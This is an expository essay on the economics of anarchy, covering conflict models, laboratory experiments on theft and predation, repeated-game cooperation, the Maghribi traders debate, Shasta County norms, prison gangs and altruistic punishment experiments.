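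One common explanation for war is that the parties misjudge each other's strength. Skaperdas thinks economists and political scientists have underrated another, which is that a war can permanently change the balance of power. In his example, two states divide 100 units of butter in each of two periods, and each has to spend 20 on guns per period. If they settle, each gets 50 − 20 = 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, the war destroys 20 units and each can expect 40 − 20 = 20. But the loser disappears, so in the second period the winner gets all 100 units and needs no guns. Each state has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 from that period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the second period. War is worth 20 + 50δ to each state and peace is worth 30 + 30δ, so both prefer war if δ is above one half.

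In this example the patient rulers are the ones who fight, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that people will keep the peace because they value their future dealings with each other. But the example relies heavily on victory bringing disarmament. If the winner had to keep spending 20 on guns because of some third state, the second period would be worth only 40 to a state that fought. War would then be worth 20 + 40δ, which is less than 30 + 30δ for every δ below 1. Fighting to end an arms race therefore makes sense only when there are few enough rivals for one victory to end it.

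### Two conditions for a lasting anarchy

In Skaperdas's basic model, each side starts with secure resources and only the output is at risk. In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the parties fight over the resources themselves, such as the land that feeds them. He called this anarchy a spontaneous order rather than chaos, because each party settles on a balance between using its resources and fighting to keep or extend them. A book version with the same title (2009) opens with examples that include struggles between states, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animal territories, and fights between male elephant seals.

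Hirshleifer thought such an order was fragile. He concluded that it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if incomes stay above the minimum the parties need to survive.

Decisiveness (*m*) matters so much when the winnings can be used to fight again because it determines whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two parties spend the same fraction of their land on fighting, and the contest success function then divides all the land between them. If one party held *r* times as much as the other before the contest, it will hold *r*ᵐ times as much afterwards, so its lead shrinks if *m* is below 1 and grows if *m* is above 1. With *m* at 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 after one contest and 1.4 to 1 after two. With *m* at 2, a lead of only 1.1 to 1 grows over five contests to 1.2, 1.5, 2.1, 4.6 and then 21 to 1.

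Waste also rises faster with *m* than when only butter is at stake. If two equal parties each choose how much land to devote to fighting so as to maximize their lasting income, the simplest version of the model gives a fraction of *m*/(2 − *m*). This is a third when *m* is 0.5, as in the guns-and-butter model, but 82 percent when *m* is 0.9. As *m* approaches 1, it approaches everything they have, whereas in the guns-and-butter model the two sides still kept half. Waste rises faster because land won this year also supports next year's fighting, so a small advantage in effort is worth much more.

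The survival condition can fail even when the parties are perfectly matched. Suppose two parties evenly share land that yields 120 units, *m* is 0.5, and each needs 45 units to live. Each spends a third of its 60 units on fighting and has 40 left, which is too little. Both could live comfortably if they disarmed. If a third party joins, each holds only 40 units and spends a larger fraction on fighting (40 percent, by the same reasoning), which leaves 24.

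According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down into either amorphy or a more organized system such as hierarchy. Amorphy is his word for a formless condition in which nobody holds resources securely enough to make them worth defending. High decisiveness seems to lead to hierarchy, because a party that holds nearly all the land can give the others orders. Amorphy is closer to the condition Hobbes describes in *Leviathan*, where nobody farms or builds.

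The economist Kevin Dowd's 1997 comment on Hirshleifer's article is part of a longer argument about whether a society without a state must be this fragile. Hirshleifer's contestants decide only how hard to fight. They cannot settle, form alliances or hire protection. Skaperdas's work on settlement suggests that leaving out bargains makes anarchy look more warlike than it would be. But it also suggests that bargains backed by force may not reduce arms spending, so allowing for them would not necessarily raise the incomes on which survival depends.

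### Producers and predators in the laboratory

An experimenter can set how profitable theft is, which nobody can do in a real society. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, describe two early experiments on pairs of players. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith found that players produced less when the rules favoured taking, and that under some rules the gap between the richer and poorer player narrowed, as the paradox of power implies. Carter and Anderton found that the amount of predation changed when they made predation more effective against defence.

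Duffy and Kim studied a larger group whose members choose between producing and preying on others. Let *p* be the fraction of people who become predators and *d* the fraction of time producers spend on defence. The number of predators per producer is then P = *p*/(1 − *p*), and the ratio of defence to production is D = *d*/(1 − *d*). Producers keep a fraction 1/(1 + θP/D) of what they make and predators take the rest, where θ measures how effective predation is.

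The prediction takes two steps. Given the number of predators, a producer consumes most when D² = θP. More defence would cost too much output, and less would let the predators take too much. People also have to be indifferent between the two occupations, or they would all move to the better one. A producer's consumption is to a predator's as D is to θ, so the two are equal only when D = θ. Putting this into the first equation gives P = θ as well, and therefore

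*p* = *d* = θ/(1 + θ)

Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4. This makes 77 percent of people predators, and the few producers spend 77 percent of their time on defence. Total output is then 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 percent of what the group could produce with no predation or defence. Because their ten players could choose defence only in steps of 10 percent, the predicted outcome of the game was 7 predators and 3 producers who spend 70 percent of their time on defence. A predator would earn $0.60 per round and a producer $0.41, compared with $6.00 each if nobody preyed on others.

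The players were students at the University of Pittsburgh, and the instructions called the roles Type A and Type B, without mentioning predators. Duffy and Kim ran three sessions of 30 rounds, then three more with an eleventh player, "the agent", who announced at the start of each round how much time every producer had to spend on defence. The agent earned whatever a producer earned. Theory predicts that the agent will choose 80 percent, the lowest level at which preying is no longer profitable, and that predation will stop.

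| | Predators among ten players | Producers' time spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, predicted | 7 | 70% |
| No agent, last ten rounds | 7.5 | 56% |
| Agent sets defence, predicted | 0 | 80% |
| Agent sets defence, last ten rounds | 0.6 | 79% |

Without an agent, the averages are close to the prediction for predators but below it for defence. One session accounts for most of the shortfall. Its producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and in two of its 30 rounds all ten players chose to prey, so there was nothing to steal. This is Hirshleifer's amorphy, though it never lasted more than a round. Duffy and Kim point out that no player in the unstable session regularly produced, whereas each of the other sessions had one who produced in all of the last ten rounds. Most players moved back and forth between the two roles.

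The agents took about ten rounds to discover that 80 percent defence would stop predation. All three were later tempted to relax it, and they told the experimenters that they had hoped to lower defence gradually while everyone kept producing, until the group reached the world without theft. But whenever an agent lowered defence to 70 percent, four to eight players became predators.

A producer under the agent's rule could earn $1.20 per round, about twice as much as people could expect without an agent and a fifth of what they could have had if nobody stole. The difference over the whole session was smaller, partly because of those early rounds. People earned an average of $34.95 with an agent and $28.60 without one. The agent could not take more than a producer earned or go back on his announcement, so the experiment shows what a government might be worth if it had no wish to prey on its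 subjects. The agent also both told everyone how much defence was needed and forced them to provide it, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Duffy and Kim suggest a version in which the agent could only recommend a level, which would show whether the advice alone was enough.

### Can people talk their way out?

Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson created a less restricted anarchy in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* (2008). Players could leave their property earning money, or use it to steal and to defend themselves. If efficiency means the share of property left earning money, it averaged 42.9 percent across eight groups of six and ranged from 13.7 to 70.6 percent. The groups almost never agreed unanimously to stop stealing.

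These players may have failed because they had no chat room. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) added one to a similar game. In each session, six students started with 19 to 29 units of property each, depending on their quiz score, and played for 40 minutes without knowing when the session would end. They could move units from earning into offence or defence at any time. An attack's chance of success was the attacker's offence divided by the attacker's offence plus the target's defence, which is the contest success function with *m* = 1. In half of the twelve sessions, players could also form groups that automatically pooled their defence, lent each other offensive units and had a private chat room.

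Smith and colleagues took the idea for these groups from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He argued in 1974 that people in a state of nature would join protective associations, and that the strongest would gradually absorb the others and come to resemble a state. If he was right, the groups should have merged into one and the stealing should have died down.

Neither happened reliably. Efficiency averaged 27.7 percent with groups and 35.1 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. In one session all six players belonged to a single group for a while and went on robbing each other at the same rate. Smith and colleagues suspect that groups made things worse by encouraging players to think in terms of "us" and "them", and they counted far more uses of "they" and "them" in the sessions with groups (10.2 per session against 1.8). But two sessions with efficiencies of 61 and 88 percent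 raised the average for players without groups. The median was higher with groups, at 25 percent against 18. With only six sessions of each kind, it is safer to conclude that groups failed to help than that they did harm.

Chat made no measurable difference either, compared with Powell and Wilson's silent players. In each of the four sessions that eventually reached full cooperation, one or more players had kept urging the others to stop stealing. In the best of these sessions, the players tried to return what they had stolen. But one person could easily prevent an agreement. In another session, five players wanted a truce and pleaded with a sixth, who hardly replied, and they never managed to make a truce without him.

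Communication did much more in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016), a larger study of 580 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. In each of 24 periods, each member of a five-person group divided 10 tokens between producing, stealing, protecting their own property and protecting everyone's. Selfish players who expected the others to be selfish too would put 3 tokens into production and 7 into theft, earning 39 units per period. If everyone only produced, they would earn 70.

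Groups that could not communicate put an average of 4.83 tokens into production. Groups that could chat before the first period and during five later breaks put in 8.12 and stole less than half as much. Of the 40 chatting groups, 25 averaged at least 8 tokens, while none of the 37 silent groups did. In a further 39 groups, Ahn and colleagues let people chat but made it much harder to see who had been stealing. This made little difference, so chat probably did not help mainly by letting people catch thieves and steal from them in return. Groups that talked more about such punishment did no better than others, but groups did better when more members had agreed on a plan that did not mention it.

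Talk may have worked so much better here than in the game that Smith and colleagues ran because of its timing. Ahn's groups had four minutes to make a plan before anybody could steal, while Smith's players had to negotiate during continuous attacks, often after losing property to the people they were supposed to trust. This is only a guess, since the games differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by giving Smith's players a few minutes to talk before the start.

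Ahn and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier version of the game, in which members could vote to make contributions to common protection compulsory. Purely selfish players should have voted for it and secured 81 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, but the groups achieved only 48 percent. Groups that had only chat achieved 77 percent. Enforced protection uses up resources that people who trust each other can put to work, as when Duffy and Kim's agents spent 80 percent of their time on defence. But trust is easier to destroy than enforced protection. Ahn and colleagues observed that one determined thief could start a cycle of theft and counter-theft in a group that might otherwise have cooperated.

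### Students in a laboratory

The players in these last four experiments were all, or very probably all, students, and they played for between about 40 minutes and two hours. Ahn and colleagues accept that students may not represent other people, but cite research in which students behaved much like everyone else, or a little more selfishly. If so, using students might make anarchy look slightly worse than it is.

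The short sessions are a more serious limitation, because they leave Hirshleifer's two conditions almost untested. Nobody in a laboratory can fall below the income needed to survive. A player who lost everything in Smith and colleagues' game still received $7 for turning up. In Duffy and Kim's game, everyone began each round with a fresh supply of time, so no predator could use his winnings to conquer the rest, however decisive predation was. Players in the other experiments could accumulate stolen property, but they didn't have years to build an army or a reputation, or children to inherit a feud.

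The students had also grown up under governments and brought ideas about theft and fairness with them. Macpherson's point about Hobbes applies to them too, since they were members of a civilized society who spent an hour without police. Even then, some enforcement remained. The experimenters guaranteed that nobody would get hurt and that everyone would receive the money he had earned or stolen. Smith and colleagues also banned threats from the chat room, and any player who made one would have had to leave without his earnings.

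## How can self-interested people keep order with no enforcer?

*Of the obligation of promises*, a chapter of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together, but neither cares about the other. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no help in return for working today, so he stays at home. His neighbour then does the same, and both lose their harvests. Hobbes had likewise argued that whoever performs his side of a bargain first cannot count on the other to perform his.

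Hume thought nobody could cure human selfishness, but that people could learn to satisfy it indirectly by cooperating, even without a sovereign. I do a stranger a service because I expect him to return it, and he returns it because he wants another one and hopes to continue such exchanges "with me or with others". A promise strengthens this incentive because people will never trust the speaker again if he breaks it. In Hume's account, then, people cooperate to keep both their partner's future help and everyone else's trust. Game theorists have since worked out when each of these incentives is enough to sustain cooperation.

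### The value of meeting again

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section over and over, with the same payoffs (3 each for keeping the agreement, 5 for breaking it alone, 1 each if both break it). Each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. If δ is again the discount factor, keeping the agreement for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

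and breaking it now is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. When δ is 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

The discount factor, δ, combines patience with the chance of meeting again. Someone who cares about tomorrow as much as today, but thinks each dealing has an even chance of being the last, has a δ of 0.5. He expects only two dealings on average, so the requirement is fairly easy to meet. But the players must not know which dealing will be the last. If both know they will part after the tenth harvest, neither has a reason to help at the tenth. Nothing they do at the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to help at the ninth either, and the same reasoning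 applies to every earlier harvest.

The threat of permanent retaliation needs no outside enforcer, because once trust has gone, each player does best to defect for as long as the other does. But the threat is weakened if the players can forgive each other and start again, which would benefit both. A player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Permanent retaliation also means that one honest mistake ends cooperation for good.

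The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized these ideas in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as above. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won again against more than 60 entries from people who knew the first result. Tit for tat can never score more than its partner in a single match, so it won by sustaining cooperation with many partners. Its success depended on which programs had entered, since a lone cooperator gains nothing among programs that always defect. It also does badly when players make errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until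 another accident breaks the pattern.

### Taylor's reply to Hobbes

Some economists did not accept that repeated interaction could replace a state. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes a group in Virginia who began modelling anarchy in the early 1970s. Most of them, including Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock and James Buchanan, treated it as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that people would do better to set up a government. Thomas Hogarty supported this view with case studies of brown rats, the boys in the novel *Lord of the Flies* and a prison camp in the American Civil War, the only one of the three that involved real people.

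J. Patrick Gunning had a better argument for doubting that even endlessly repeated trade would be safe. He gave the example of a pygmy and a giant who need a "super-giant" to hold them to a contract. The condition on δ shows why. Retaliation deters the giant only if he loses something when the pygmy stops cooperating. Suppose he could still take 2.9 per round from an unwilling pygmy, instead of the 1 that a player normally gets after trust breaks down. He would then keep the agreement only if δ were at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95. Reciprocity therefore relies on something like Hobbes's premise that people are roughly equal in power.

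The political theorist Michael Taylor answered Hobbes in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) by modelling the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. According to Powell and Stringham's summary, he showed that people can keep cooperating without a state, each on condition that others do, when the long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from defecting. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, each player gets 32 per round if everyone contributes. A free rider gets 44 once and, if the others then stop contributing, 20 per round from then on. Contributing is at least as good as free riding if 32 ≥ 44(1 − δ) + 20δ, which again requires a δ of at least 0.5.

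Group size alone hardly changes this threshold. If a hundred players share the pot and each token in it still produces 1.6 for the group, the required δ rises only to 0.62. But the arrangement breaks more easily in a larger group. If each player has a 1 percent chance per round of failing to contribute by accident, four players will get through a round without a lapse 96 percent of the time, but a hundred players will do so only 37 percent of the time. The group could agree to overlook a few lapses, but then each member would be tempted to withhold his contribution on purpose, expecting the group to overlook it.

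### Bad outcomes can also last

The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, generalizes the argument. It applies to people who play the same game indefinitely and can see what everyone has done. Any average payoffs that the players could jointly produce can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could hold him down to. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give both of them more than 1.

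This includes some very unpleasant arrangements. Suppose Ann always cooperates while Bob cooperates every other round, and both know that any further defection will end cooperation for good. Ann averages 1.5 per round and Bob 4. If δ is 0.9, neither gains by deviating. Ann accepts these terms because permanent conflict would give her only 1. Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

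The folk theorem therefore answers Hobbes's claim that lasting cooperation is impossible without a common power, but it does not predict that people will cooperate. Something else has to explain why they settle on one equilibrium rather than another. Hume seems to have seen part of this. In *Putting the Problem of Social Order Into Perspective*, Güth, Kliemt and Mantzavinos (2012) credit him with an account based on self-interest in repeated games, but stress that he went beyond it to conventions, rule-following and what he and his contemporaries called "opinion".

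### Honesty among strangers

Many people deal with each other only once. Honesty can still pay if future partners hear about past conduct. Suppose a player meets a new partner in every round, and everyone learns of an act of cheating with probability q. A known cheat gets 1 in every later round, because nobody keeps agreements with him, while an undetected one goes on getting 3. Cheating once is then worth

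5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3]/(1 − δ)

Honesty, worth 3/(1 − δ), is at least as good if q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

News of cheating can also be certain to spread but arrive too late. If a cheat can complete *k* dishonest deals before everyone finds out, he gets 5 from each of them and 1 from each deal afterwards. He then does at least as well by staying honest only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. The table gives both limits.

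| δ | Lowest chance of exposure that keeps people honest | Most dishonest deals a cheat may complete before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |

Patient people need little gossip to keep them honest. At a δ of 0.9, a person does at least as well by being honest as by cheating, even if only one cheat in nine is noticed. But this calculation assumes that reports of cheating are true and are attached to the right person. Someone who can take a new name escapes his record, which is a particular problem with software agents.

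In theory, even a community without gossip can enforce honesty. The economists Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) studied groups in which a player who has been cheated starts cheating everybody he meets, and his victims do the same. Anyone who cheats has to fear that the cheating will spread and come back to him. This makes honesty an equilibrium if people are patient enough for the size of the group, but one act of cheating can ruin relations among people who did nothing wrong. Real communities more often try to punish the cheat himself.

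### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a long voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods, but the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Historians know about these traders mainly from papers in the Cairo Geniza, a Fustat synagogue's storeroom for discarded writings.

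In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif used these papers to argue that the traders had formed a "coalition" and shared information about agents' reputations. He argued that agents stayed honest because cheating one merchant would lose them the business of the rest.

Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that a merchant who has lost nothing to a cheat still has a reason to join a boycott of him, even if the cheat is good at his job. An agent with a bad name has less to lose by cheating again, so it costs more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10, δ is 0.9, and after each venture there is a one-in-five chance that agent and merchant have to part for reasons beyond their control. An agent with a good name will find another merchant at once, so a wage of 1 per venture is worth 10 to him over time, which is just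 enough to stop him stealing. A known cheat who has found a job will not find another, so the same wage is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6, to him. A merchant would have to pay him 2.8 per venture to stop him stealing. It is cheaper to hire somebody else, so nobody needs to punish merchants who ignore the boycott.

The argument depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect others to keep hiring an agent who has cheated, he has as much to lose by cheating again as any other agent has by cheating, so they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks Genoa was closer to this case, where merchants relied on courts and on their own dealings with each agent.

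In the letters, Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, suspected of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, complained that his correspondents were ashamed to receive his letters. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network, so the boycott may have ruined an honest man. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a colleague's pepper at a low price and later got a higher one for his own. He shared the gain with the colleague, even though no law required it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation with other traders.

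Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, argued that no such coalition existed. The Maghribis could use Jewish courts and, beyond them, Muslim judges and officials, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many of their partnerships were formal legal contracts. In the later published version, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. They conclude that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

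Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, points out that this is far from their 2008 position that the legal system was the traders' main means of enforcement. In the main published collection of 745 documents, 29 come from courts, and at most six of these concern disputes between merchants and agents. Thirteen cases concern the estates of agents who died abroad, which had to go to court. He also found that 71 percent of the Maghribi traders worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 percent in Genoa. His theory predicts this, because when an agent has capital of his own, the others have something to withhold if he cheats.

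The scarcity of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because a court that everyone feared would also have few cases. Greif himself says that the number of cases "is not a useful indicator" of whether an institution enforced contracts. The pattern of the traders' occupations seems to be stronger evidence, since it is harder to explain by fear of judges. However, Greif denies ever having claimed that the coalition was exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with a passage Edwards and Ogilvie quote from his 1989 article, describing an implicit contract under which each merchant "will employ only member agents".

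By 2012 both sides agreed that the traders had used reputation and courts, but they disagreed about how much each had mattered. The Maghribis are a poor example of life without a common power, because they lived under Muslim rulers with soldiers and judges. But they do show that reputation can protect dealings that a court would have trouble policing, such as an agent's report of the price he got in a distant port.

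### A judge who keeps records

Greif accepts that courts helped the Maghribis partly by making misconduct public. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modeled this function in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990). Their example was the fairs of Champagne in medieval France, where merchants from distant cities met people they might never see again. The "law merchant" in their model is a private judge who cannot seize goods or imprison anyone.

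Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. The two then trade, honestly or not. A cheated trader can take his case to the judge, but only if he enquired beforehand. If he wins, the judge awards him damages, which the loser can refuse to pay. The judge records any refusal, and later traders who enquire will learn about it and will not deal honestly with the loser.

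The rule about enquiring first gives traders a reason to collect information, which gossip alone does not. Collecting it takes effort, and if everybody is honest there is otherwise little reason to do it. In the model, a trader who does not enquire loses his right to complain, so his partner can cheat him without being punished.

With the payoffs used above, suppose an enquiry costs 0.25 and δ is 0.9. Damages must be more than 2 to cancel the gain from cheating, but low enough that the loser prefers to pay. Honest trade brings him 2.75 per round after the fee, while a trader on the blacklist gets 1, so refusing to pay loses him 1.75 in every later round. The discounted total of these losses is 1.75 × 0.9/0.1, or 15.75, so any award between 2 and 15.75 works. If δ is 0.6, the upper limit falls to about 2.6. If δ is 0.5, the limit is below 2 and no award works.

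The model shows how a judge without force can be useful, but the Champagne fairs probably did not work this way. Historians, including Edwards and Ogilvie in a separate article on the fairs, have objected that the counts of Champagne provided courts and officials who had the power to compel. The judge also needs a reason to be honest, since he could demand bribes for a clean record. Milgrom, North and Weingast argue that the loss of future fees can restrain him, which makes him a player in the repeated game too.

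An arbitrator may also help people who would otherwise fight. According to *Arbitration in Anarchy* (Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden, 2020), the parties must want to bring him the dispute, the loser must prefer the settlement to a fight, and the arbitrator must gain from the work. He therefore has to propose terms that reflect how a fight would go. One of the paper's examples is the Commission that New York's mafia families set up after a gang war in the 1930s. In the paper's model, people decide whether to invest in becoming strong before they know whom they will face. More of them do so when arbitration is available, because they lose less by contesting a prize. Ferejohn and his colleagues could not establish in general whether arbitration reduces the total amount of fighting.

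### Straying cattle in Shasta County

In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, northern California, who could go to court but mostly ignored the courts. Their cattle sometimes strayed onto a neighbour's land and damaged it. The law made the owner of the cattle liable in some parts of the county, but generally not in others. Economists had long used a dispute between a rancher and a farmer as a textbook example of two people bargaining based on their legal rights.

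Ellickson found that neighbours seldom knew the law well and applied the same rule on both sides of the legal boundary. The rule was that a good neighbour looks after his animals and makes up for what they do. Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, which they expected to balance out over the years. Somebody whose cattle had eaten a neighbour's grass might make up for it by helping him mend a fence. Neighbours thought it unneighbourly to sue or even to demand money. If an owner ignored complaints, people first gossiped about him and might later threaten to harm the animal. Carrying out such a threat is risky, and why anybody would take that risk on behalf of others is a separate question.

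The people Ellickson studied expected to remain neighbours for a long time. They dealt with each other over water, fences and other matters as well as cattle, so someone who behaved badly in one matter could suffer for it in another. Residents turned to the law more readily when they dealt with outsiders, for example after a motorist had hit a cow. Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make their members better off as a whole. The folk theorem does not guarantee this, and norms that benefit members may harm people outside the group. The ranchers also knew that the sheriff would come if a quarrel turned violent, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without a sheriff.

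### How large can such a community be?

Hume doubted that reciprocity would work for large projects. In *Of the origin of government*, he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because they struggle to agree on a plan and each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. He also thought that people prefer a small benefit now to a much larger one later, which in modern terms means their δ is often too low. He saw this preference as the reason society needs magistrates.

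Reputation also deters fraud less in larger communities. Suppose news of a fraud reaches 50 people in a community of N, however large N is, and each later partner is a random member of the community. If the cheat then behaves honestly, each later partner has a 50/N chance of knowing about the fraud. By the same calculation as before, a single fraud leaves the cheat better off once N exceeds 450 if δ is 0.9, or 75 if δ is 0.6.

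Avinash Dixit's *Lawlessness and economics* examines the private arrangements that people use where the state enforces contracts badly, including long-term relationships, social networks, arbitration and enforcement for profit. In one of its models, traders live around a circle. They gain more from trading with distant people, who have different things to offer, but they meet those people less often, and news of cheating is less likely to travel that far. If the circle is small, everyone can be honest with everyone. Beyond a certain size, people are honest only with those nearby, and this honest neighbourhood shrinks as the circle grows further, because a larger share of a trader's dealings is with people who will never hear what he did. A state that enforces contracts at a cost is worth paying for only in a large enough world. Communities of middling size can therefore do worst, because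 they are too large for news of cheating to keep everyone honest but would gain too little from a state to justify its cost.

California's prisons show what may happen when a community grows too large to keep order through gossip. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek describes how prisoners once lived by an informal "convict code" of not informing on each other, paying their debts and minding their own business. Nobody was in charge of enforcing it, but prisoners who broke it lost standing, and others might refuse to help them or attack them. This worked while the prisons were fairly small and most inmates knew one another by reputation.

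From the late 1950s onwards, gangs took over much of this work. The state's prison population eventually grew from tens of thousands to more than 170,000, and a prisoner could no longer know much about most of the people he dealt with, but he did not need to if he knew their gang. A gang answers for its members' debts and behaviour. If a member cannot pay for his drugs, the others may pay for him, make him work off the debt or beat him themselves. A creditor therefore has to keep track of a few gangs instead of thousands of strangers. Skarbek argues that gangs have an interest in limiting disorder because riots and lockdowns interrupt the drug trade.

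The growth in prisoner numbers does not fully explain the gangs, because the main ones had formed by about 1970 and the steepest growth came after 1980. Skarbek also points to the arrival of younger, more violent inmates and to growing ethnic divisions, which would have made the old code harder to maintain even in a prison of the same size. Women's prisons offer some support for his argument about size. California imprisons far fewer women than men, and the women still rely on something like the convict code and have no comparable gangs. But women in prison also tend to be less violent than men, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size either.

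## Why would anyone bear the cost of punishing rule-breakers?

A rancher in Shasta County who carries out a threat against a neighbour's straying bull risks a feud, while everybody nearby benefits if the neighbour then mends his fence. Greif's merchants lost little by refusing to hire a known cheat, but many other sanctions require the punisher to spend money or time, or to risk their safety. Such punishment is itself a public good. This creates the second-order free-rider problem, in which people can keep a rule but leave others to enforce it.

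In the four-player public goods game from the opening section, each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. Suppose players can also punish each other after seeing what everyone gave, spending 1 token for every 3 they take away. Ann spends 2 tokens to take 6 from Bob, who gave nothing, and Bob then gives 4 tokens more in each later round. Each player now receives an extra 1.6 tokens from the pot per round. After one round, Ann is still 0.4 tokens worse off than if she hadn't punished Bob, while the two players who didn't punish him are 1.6 better off. After two rounds, she has gained 1.2 and they have each gained 3.2, so each of the three would rather someone else had punished Bob.

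Ann does much worse in a large group. If 100 players share the pot and each token still produces 1.6 for the group, Bob's 4 extra tokens bring her only 0.064 tokens per round, so she needs 32 rounds to recover her 2 tokens. She won't recover any of them if she never meets Bob again.

Punishment can also leave the group poorer, even when it raises contributions. Ann loses 2 tokens and Bob loses 6, while Bob's extra contributions raise the four players' total earnings by only 2.4 tokens per round. The group therefore takes four rounds to recover the loss.

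### Talking and fining

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists Walker and Gardner tested the assumption that people cannot make credible commitments unless an outside agent enforces them. Eight players repeatedly divided their tokens between a safe investment and a common-pool resource whose returns fell as the group put more into it. Players who had 25 tokens each and could neither talk nor punish got only 21 percent of the largest profit the resource could yield.

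When players could pay a fee to fine each other but still could not talk, the figure rose to 37 percent. Fees and fines then reduced this to 9 percent, so fining without discussion made things worse. A single discussion without fines raised the profit to 55 percent. Groups that had one discussion and chose to adopt fines got 93 percent, or 90 after paying for them. These groups may already have been more cooperative, since they had chosen the system. But groups that had one discussion and had to accept fines still kept 67 percent.

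Selfish players might have punished in this experiment to increase their own later earnings, since they stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could learn who had behaved badly. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tried to remove that incentive. Their 112 students played the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. "Partners" stayed in one group, while "strangers" joined a new random group each round, and nobody could track another player's record across rounds. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round, and the punisher's total cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. Selfish players would not punish in the last round, because they could no longer gain from it. Expecting this, they would not punish in earlier rounds either, and nobody would contribute.

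| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the rest lost about two thirds of his earnings for the round. Most players who were punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round, by an average of 3.8 tokens among strangers and 4.6 among partners. In another version, 48 players never met the same person twice but still punished, even in the last round.

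Fehr and Gächter later called this behaviour altruistic punishment. As Elster (2005) explains the term, the punisher gets nothing back, but third parties may benefit when the offender behaves better towards them. The punisher need not act out of kindness.

In the first round, both partners and strangers earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on and ended about 20 percent ahead. Strangers earned more with it only from the ninth round and ended about 10 percent ahead. If the experiment had run for five rounds instead of ten, it would have suggested that punishment left strangers worse off.

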